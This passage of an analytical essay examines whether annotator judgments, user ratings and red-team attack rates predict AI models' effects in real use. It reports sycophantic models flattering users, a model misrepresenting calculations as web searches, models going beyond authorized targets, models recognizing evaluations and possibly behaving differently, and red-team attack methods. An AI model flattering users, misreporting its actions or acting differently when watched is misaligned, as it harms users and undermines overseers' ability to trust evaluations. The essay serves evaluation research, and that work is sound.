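With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 3 trained on these pairs beat a version trained on GPT-4's own preferences in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. When GPT-4 also received a summary of what the user had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. GPT-4 had also written the summaries and the preferred responses. It agreed with human experts 57% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. In this study and the other two, the complaints came from real users, but no real users tried the finished models, so the studies don't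 show that a model trained on complaints would satisfy the users who make them.

### Which offline rankings to trust

Offline scores best predicted A/B test results when they were based on the same kind of behavior that the test measured. Past hearts predicted future hearts, and past return visits helped predict engagement. Scores based on other ideas of quality, such as those from Meta's automated judges and from the language models that ranked forum answers, were worse predictors. A helpfulness score, even an accurate one, may therefore be a poor guide for a developer who wants more return visits.

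A large difference between two models makes it easier to rank them correctly, but only if the score works for models of that kind. Meta's raw score gave high-confidence but consistently wrong results for candidates unlike those it had scored accurately before. Scoring more conversations would have increased the confidence without improving the accuracy, because the error was systematic. With closely matched models, the usual problem is that the difference is hard to detect. The score may point in the right direction or show no difference, and the A/B test itself often can't tell the models apart.

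Training a model to raise its score also changes what the score measures. Users' heart reactions seemed a reasonable sign of satisfaction across ten model versions that had not been trained to attract them. After training, some of the extra hearts went to models that said goodbye too often. RLHF trains models on annotators' labels, so it carries the same risk. Agreement between labels and users before training is therefore weak evidence that they will agree afterwards.

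These studies provide little direct evidence about hired annotators. Assessors' judgments of search results predicted which rankings people preferred, but people did not find more when they used higher-scoring rankings. In Meta's experiment with hearts, a reward model trained on annotators' labels ranked three chatbots in the opposite order from users. Three chatbots built to differ in one respect are not enough to support a general rule.

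A company could collect better evidence by recording its annotators' verdict before every A/B test and leaving it unchanged afterwards, as Li and colleagues did with their frozen score. This would take many tests. If annotators picked the version that users favored in 15 of 20 experiments with a clear winner, their long-run success rate could still be anywhere from about 51%, barely better than chance, to 91%.

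## When people approve of what does not help them

If a company's annotators picked the winner of every A/B test, the company would know that they can predict what users choose, but not whether those choices are good for the users. People can approve of a chatbot that flatters them or keep using a tool that slows them down.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

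OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good, although none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who talk to each new model felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

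User data misled OpenAI twice, first when thumbs ratings helped train the model and again when those ratings counted in the A/B test, along with side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Training on the ratings made them weaker evidence that the model was better, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot. The informal judgments that proved right came from people whose job was to assess the model.

Those testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, so their success is weak evidence about ordinary annotators. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were a weak warning.

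User feedback helped OpenAI discover the mistake during two days of monitoring after the full release. The company has since said that it will block a launch over a model's personality even when A/B tests look good. It published no measurements of harm to users, so the episode shows that users approved of behavior OpenAI didn't want, but not that the behavior was bad for them.

### Thumbs up for misleading conversations

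Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and academic colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for possible harm to users (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They flagged a conversation if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to the model. For example, Claude might agree that a user's relatives were spying on them, call a partner "toxic", or write a breakup message for the user to send word for word.

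A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Of the three harms, false beliefs most often received a severe grade, in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms.

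Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more kindly than technical ones doesn't fully explain it.

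Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs up was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values or had adopted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs, but it was still above average when they had come to believe something false.

The method partly explains this difference. The classifiers often identified a harmful action from remarks such as "I regretted it instantly", and someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs up. Most people who had acted on a false belief expressed no regret, because they still held the belief. Ratings seem to depend on whether users notice a problem, so ratings are least useful when a user has been thoroughly misled.

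Sharma and colleagues can't say that users preferred the misleading responses, because those users never saw an alternative. Someone who gave a thumbs up when Claude called their partner toxic might have liked a more careful answer just as much. The ratings also cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to leave one.

The team then tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models (also called reward models) would favor such responses. Claude Opus 4.5 generated 3,600 conversations in which a user invited a harmful response, for instance by asking the model to confirm a dubious claim. The researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to draw one out and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. If the preference model favored harmful responses, its top choice should be harmful more often as it chose from more candidates.

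Harmful responses didn't become much more or less common. This preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses, didn't have the strong preference for harmful ones that users' ratings might suggest. But it didn't discourage them either, so training on it alone probably wouldn't remove them. The prompts were artificial and deliberately provocative, and the model that graded the responses was inconsistent, so the result may not hold for ordinary requests.

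Evidence from both companies suggests that users' clicks can be a worse guide than the reward signals developers already have. Neither company says how much of its main signal comes from hired annotators, so the evidence doesn't directly compare annotators with users.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can measure approval and its consequences in the same people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but 11 leading AI models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

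The team then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a response that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model set up either to take their side or not to. The table shows how much the flattering version changed people's answers on scales from 1 to 7.

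| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People who read the flattering response thought it was better and were less inclined to make peace. Some also wrote a message to the other person, in which 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

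The people who only imagined a dispute were in much the same position as annotators judging on a user's behalf, and they too rated the flattering response higher. Annotators might therefore predict users' approval correctly and still reward the response that makes users more stubborn. In the second experiment, participants rated a response lower if they thought an AI had written it, but the response influenced them just as much.

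The harm is less certain in the live chats. The team deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, in an earlier version of the paper), and nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The experiments also had no neutral response, so the difference of 0.49 could arise because flattery made people less conciliatory, criticism made them more so, or both. The team measured intentions right after the conversation and did not follow up on whether anyone made peace.

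### Feeling faster and being faster

Programming has clearer outcomes, because code either passes its tests or doesn't, and researchers can time the work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some worked alone, and the rest used one of seven AI models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window.

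Developers of coding tools often count how often programmers accept suggestions or copy code from a chat. In this experiment, those counts tracked how helpful programmers thought the model was, but not how well they performed. Models with higher scores on standard coding tests helped people work faster, though not in proportion to their scores. An offline test with checkable answers was therefore a better guide to benefit than what users chose to accept or copy. However, with only about 30 people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest link between those choices and performance.

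People can also approve of wrong answers because checking them is hard, as it was for the evaluators who had three minutes to judge an answer. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), programmers asked GitHub Copilot whether a medical-records system met requirements drawn from American privacy law. They agreed with 91–94% of its assessments, but its F1 score against two experts' verdicts was only 38%. For a requirement about procedures for creating passwords, Copilot pointed to the code for resetting them, and the participant strongly agreed.

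The researchers also report that task success did not predict users' satisfaction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they tested 21 possible predictors on only 32 conversations. Task success was the last predictor they dropped, with a p-value of 0.13, so a larger study might well have found a link.

The best-known gap between perceived and actual benefit comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. For those tasks, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

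In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| | Change in completion time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the first experiment | −39% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
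| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first experiment, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took an average of 119 minutes with it, and the developers believed it had taken about 80. The interval is wide, but a 20% saving lies far outside it. The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long each task took. These reports added up to a slowdown even though the developers thought they had worked faster overall, so specific questions about recent work may get more reliable answers than general ones.

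The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025 and to experts who knew their code unusually well. METR thinks developers probably worked faster with AI by early 2026, but it calls the newer data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so the true speedup may be larger than the table shows.

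Developers may also be better at telling where AI helps than how much it helps. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 6% across all tasks. This is one person's reanalysis of the same flawed data, but it is a reason not to dismiss users' judgments altogether.

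Working faster can also add less value than people think. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. If a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of three, for example, the time saved adds little value if the researcher wouldn't have made the chart without AI.

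Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

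### A month with a friendly chatbot

Researchers can't evaluate companionship by timing a task or running tests, so they have to measure well-being directly and wait for effects to appear. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,028 British adults. They altered the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

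After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. If both trends continued at the same rate, the difference would disappear after about 11 more conversations, but they might well level off. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

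People grew more attached to the warm versions even as they found them less appealing. Those who used them were an average of 6 points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet on standard questionnaires, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, with a 95% interval of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. They also had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection.

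Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to dependence. That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because they sorted people into four groups by whether liking and wanting rose or fell, and random drift could put about a quarter of people in each. The randomized comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

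The trial is better evidence about the effects of warmth than about the effects of using AI, because every participant talked to an AI at least once. The researchers compared daily users with another 1,506 people who had a single conversation, but didn't assign people to the groups at random.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe another British trial, with 2,302 people, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Acting on advice is a stronger sign of trust than a thumbs up, but doing so did not improve these users' well-being.

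### Who decides what helps?

Critics could object that developers should not tell adults they are wrong about what they like. On this view, people who enjoy a warm chatbot know it is a chatbot, and a company that made it colder for their own good would be treating them like children. Sharma and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think people have to discover their own values, and that a model that replaced users' judgments with its own could disempower them, even if it was meant to help. They also point out that deferring to others is often sensible, as when patients trust their doctors, and that the high ratings may reflect a real wish to defer.

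The objection is weak when a product fails at what the user wanted from it. The developers in METR's study wanted to finish their tasks sooner, so telling them that AI had slowed them down doesn't impose anyone else's values. The objection is stronger against Cheng and colleagues, who treat willingness to apologize as the better outcome. The warm chatbots are a harder case because they slightly improved people's mood right after each conversation, and a person can reasonably want that even if it does nothing for their health a month later.

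But a company that follows users' ratings is not neutral either, because it decides how much those ratings count in training. The GPT-4o update changed the model even for people who had never rated a response. What people want also depends partly on what they have been using. Using a warm chatbot for a month made people want more AI companionship, so their later enthusiasm is not independent evidence that the warm version was the right one to give them. Some companies now let users choose a chatbot's tone. This respects users' wishes, but few can know in advance that the choice may affect how attached they become.

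### Asking again later

A company can respect users' judgment without relying on their first impressions if it asks them to judge again once they know how things turned out. The 2025 study *RLHS* proposed doing this with simulated consequences. A company could also show annotators real ones, such as the bill a user received after relying on a contract summary.

Sharma and colleagues suggest training on users' long-term outcomes and having chatbots check in with users from time to time. METR recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of finished work more objectively than the person who did it. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That question was hypothetical, so METR also proposes asking it again when there is a real chance of losing access.

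Later judgments are hard to collect. Suppose 70% of users are still satisfied with one version of a chatbot after a month, and 60% with another. If a company surveys 2,000 users of each version and 10% reply, it will detect this difference only a little over half the time, even if the people who reply are typical. The company may also have replaced both versions by the time it has the results.

Some users will never learn that the advice was bad. If a chatbot convinces someone of a conspiracy theory, that person may be just as grateful a month later, so someone else has to check whether the theory is true. Ordinary raters may not be enough for this, since they missed many of the one-sided accounts of quarrels that clinically trained annotators caught.

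What the company asks also matters. After four weeks, people in Kirk and colleagues' trial still found the warm versions more engaging, though by a smaller margin than at the start. The lack of benefit appeared only because the researchers also asked about depression, anxiety and loneliness.

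## Do red-team judgments predict harm in real use?

A month-long trial can measure whether a friendly chatbot makes people less lonely, but harms like a model helping someone build a weapon are too rare to measure that way and too serious to wait for. Developers instead recruit people to try to make a model misbehave, and count how often they succeed.

Suppose 15% of a red team's attacks succeed. That figure predicts harm in real use only if testers try what users try, the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, raters recognize harmful replies, and harmful replies lead to harm.

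### Who attacks, and for what reward

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early Anthropic program in which 324 American crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Most came from MTurk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and they could finish at least two sets an hour. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, and at the end of each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks.

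Paying workers by the set rewards speed. Some wrote one request for an insult and resubmitted it with a different target each time, which added attacks but tested little new. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, even though the models had learned from computer code as well as text. Anthropic's staff also found a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data.

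Prizes also influence which attacks testers try. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight models. They had 50 minutes to attempt challenges from a board of 21, and seven judges scored their submissions, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,702 accepted submissions out of 6,384, or 42%. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500. Contestants held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number and only 275 about false information on citizens' rights, probably because they chose challenges that looked fun or winnable. Many real users ask about their rights, but they have little reason to look for a planted credit card number.

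The following year's organizers wanted reports on flaws instead of single bad answers. They wrote in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that single examples can show where to look but are not a proper evaluation of a model's performance. The model's developer accepted or rejected each report, and independent experts helped settle disputes. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), the rubric covered whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation.

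At DEF CON in 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest that used an automatic grader and let contestants appeal to human judges. It offered four $250 prizes for quality and creativity, including one for the most elegant exploit. Rewarding elegance encourages testers to avoid the crude requests that ordinary users are more likely to make. A Singaporean program instead tried to broaden the group of testers. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages.

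### From an attack rate to a rate in use

Attackers and ordinary users may prompt models in similar ways. The final report on the 2023 contest, summarized in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), found that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from normal prompting. People who share their opinions with a chatbot may accidentally steer it towards the answer they want to hear. ITPro Today adds that contestants found it hard to make the models break their own rules but easy to get false statements out of them. The similarity to normal prompting makes the attacks more relevant to real use, but it doesn't show how often users do the same things.

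That frequency matters a great deal. Suppose a developer tests equal numbers of two types of attack. Type A succeeds 8% of the time and type B 2%, so the overall attack success rate is 5%. Among real conversations, 1 in 10,000 contains an attempt of type A and 1 in 1,000 an attempt of type B. The failure rate in use is then:

(1/10,000 × 8%) + (1/1,000 × 2%) = 28 per million conversations

Type A accounts for 80% of the failures in the test but only 29% of those in use. Suppose that in a new version of the model, type A's success rate halved to 4% but type B's rose to 3%. A developer who looked only at the test would see the attack success rate fall from 5% to 3.5% and think the model had become safer, but the failure rate in use would rise from 28 to 34 per million.

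The developer could avoid this mistake by weighting each type of attack by how often users attempt it, which requires logs of real conversations. Testers' attempts would also have to succeed as often as users' do, but a skilled tester working for a prize will probably succeed more often than a user who tries once and gives up.

Collecting attacks from real users instead of commissioning them makes the wording realistic, but some kinds of request can still be overrepresented. OpenAI uses a test set called Challenging Prompts in launch decisions. The prompts come from real conversations in which its models misbehaved, so they are a poor sample of everything users ask.

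### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also test a new model on a random sample of recent conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the same grader checked real replies, so the team could compare its forecasts with what happened.

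The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. The last four columns are rates per 100,000 replies. The team turned results on the Challenging Prompts into forecasts by using the relationship between test results and real rates in three earlier models.

| Behavior | Challenging Prompts failed | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from replay | Previous model's rate | Observed rate |
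|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | – | – | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 failed the Challenging Prompts about violence more than twice as often as those about sexual content, yet in real use sexual content was eight times as common as violent content. It also passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing but still produced such content in about 11 of every 100,000 replies in real use, possibly because developers had fixed the particular failures in the test set but not others.

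Williams and colleagues also checked whether each method predicted the direction of change. Over three releases, 13 categories of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right for 12 of them and the Challenging Prompts for seven. But three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without those three, replay was right for nine of ten and the Challenging Prompts for seven.

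Replay predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as assuming the same rates as its predecessor. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better than the assumption in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. OpenAI attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, not to changes in what users asked.

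The team filed its first forecasts before releasing GPT-5.4, then revised them with an improved method after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts therefore only partly test what OpenAI could have known before launch. The same grader also labeled both the replayed and the real replies, so if it misses some kind of harm, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will still look accurate. The sample excluded temporary chats and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people with bad intentions favor those options, the real rates are higher than the table shows.

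Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

### When a test finds no failures

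Developers sometimes report that a model passed every test. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from real use. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would have about a 5% chance of doing so, since (1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05. The result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.1%, or 100,000 failures in 100 million conversations. A larger sample lowers this limit in proportion. OpenAI notes in its work on WildChat that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the true rate is 0.003%. At that rate, there would still be 3,000 failures in 100 million conversations.

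The calculation doesn't apply to most red-team results, because red-teamers don't draw their attacks at random from real use. For example, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This is good evidence of improvement on the test, but the 0% can't be used to calculate a limit on failures in real use. In a later update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

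Replay also misses the rarest failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before any occur. They estimate the probability that each query in a sample will produce a dangerous response, even when that probability is tiny, and look at the riskiest query. They found that the riskiest query's probability rises predictably as the sample grows. As a simplified example, suppose this probability is 1 in 1,000,000 for a sample of 100 queries, 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 queries, and 1 in 10,000 for 10,000 queries. A developer could continue the trend to estimate the probability for the riskiest of a million queries.

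Their forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, and the behaviors they forecast included helping with dangerous chemistry. But extrapolating a trend this way works only if future queries resemble the sampled ones. If a new feature lets people use a model in ways nobody has tested, the old trend may not hold.

### Models that recognize a test

A model with test awareness recognizes that it is being evaluated and may behave differently as a result, much as sports-card dealers supplied better cards when they knew researchers were watching. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed test awareness in about 13% of transcripts from one automated assessment. OpenAI says that the absence of observed failures in its tests of GPT-6 Astra should be interpreted alongside its findings on test awareness.

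Traditional safety tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or tests. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious features such as exam-style questions seemed to make the tests recognizable.

Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation 26.8% of the time in tests designed to elicit deception, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in replayed ones. Replay is therefore much closer to the conditions of real use than ordinary tests are, at least for chat.

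A model that mentions tests less often may not be less aware of them. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of the tests or might just reveal its awareness less.

Awareness also matters only if it changes behavior. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4.5's remarks didn't undermine its conclusion that the model was safe, though it called them an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. In OpenAI's study, automated monitors flagged awareness as affecting the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. None of these figures measures how much safer a model looks in a test than it is in use. When awareness does change behavior, it probably makes the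 model look safer, because a model that recognizes a safety test can usually infer which answer the tester wants.

Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to test realistically because an untested agent with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulating model the original session, the relevant code and examples of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. OpenAI has since included forecasts of this kind, based on its employees' coding sessions, in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra.

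### What counts as a harmful reply

A test can use realistic requests and still give the wrong failure rate if raters misjudge the replies. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge each of 1,000 attacks. On the five-point scale, the reviewers and the original attacker agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when it also left out the attacker. The study also used a preference model to score how harmless the replies were. By that score, larger models trained with RLHF were harder to attack, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The preference model's score is less independent, because RLHF had trained the models to increase it.

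Many tests now use automated evaluators, which also disagree. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. One team member also labeled every reply by hand.

| Rater | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
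| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The human labels show no meaningful difference in safety, but a researcher who used the HarmBench classifier would conclude that Llama 3 was safer, and one who used OpenAI Moderation would conclude the opposite. The HarmBench classifier missed many replies containing fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation often flagged refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons, because it scored only the reply, and the subject was enough to trigger a flag.

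All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and they judged nearly all of those harmless. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the human annotator counted as successful attacks, so the evaluators disagreed most about the replies that determine the success rate.

One person's labels are not a definitive standard either. In PluriHarms, the same raters often gave inconsistent harm scores, and in DICES, safety specialists were stricter than crowdworkers. Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge a reply. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that crowdworkers could tell whether instructions for making a bomb or an illegal drug would work. The annotator in Wan and colleagues' study could check computer code but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

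### From a harmful reply to a harmed person

A reply can comply with a bad request without causing harm. Wan and colleagues' annotator used different rules for different subjects. For weapons and hacking, providing steps counted as a successful attack even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the article also had to be capable of causing harm, so an obviously absurd story didn't count. These rules are reasonable for deciding what a model shouldn't write, but a success rate based on them counts useless replies along with dangerous ones.

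Ganguli and colleagues found a group of 916 attacks that sought people's private information. They reviewed possible examples and found that some of the addresses appeared to be invented. An invented address doesn't leak private information, but someone could still follow it to a stranger's home.

Whether a dangerous reply hurts anyone depends on whether the user acts on it, whether it works and whether the user could have found the same thing elsewhere. In the earlier example, type A caused 8 failures per million conversations and type B caused 20. If one in ten of type A's failures led to an injury but only one in 1,000 of type B's did, type A would cause 0.8 injuries per million conversations and type B 0.02, so a developer who fixed type B first because it was more common would prevent very little harm.

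These probabilities are hard to estimate. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024), which draws on Microsoft's experience, includes among its lessons that harms such as bias are pervasive but difficult to measure. Some harm also occurs without an attack. For example, the flattering advice that made people less willing to apologize came in response to ordinary questions about quarrels.

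The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed a program to study both attacks and ordinary use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications. Each application had to handle one of three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Each scenario had three levels of testing. Model testing checked whether an application could do what its makers claimed. Red-teamers tried to make it break the scenario's rules. Field testing examined whether people using it normally encountered helpful or harmful information, according to NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*. Professional assessors annotated the conversations from all three levels, and testers filled in questionnaires.

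ARIA's design could show whether the applications that are easiest to attack also cause the most trouble in ordinary use. The program's long-term goals include learning which risks materialize and how often, according to an interview published by AFCEA. NIST (2025) draws a more limited conclusion from the pilot, which is that it showed how to combine expert judgments with testers' own perceptions. With seven applications, a correlation between red-team and field results would have to exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant, even if all seven had done the same task. The field testers were also not quite ordinary users, since NIST describes their conditions as "pseudo-real world".

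### Finding failures without estimating rates

Red-teamers can reply that their job is to find failures, not to estimate how common they are. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which similarly defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws".

SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. An early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when an external layer of safety filters was switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so users would probably not have encountered the problem. But the tests exposed a weakness in one layer of protection,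 and OpenAI could fix it without knowing how many users would make such requests.

The reply is convincing in cases like this, where someone can fix the failure or where a single case would be unacceptable. It doesn't justify using an attack success rate to claim that one model is safer for users than another. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate.

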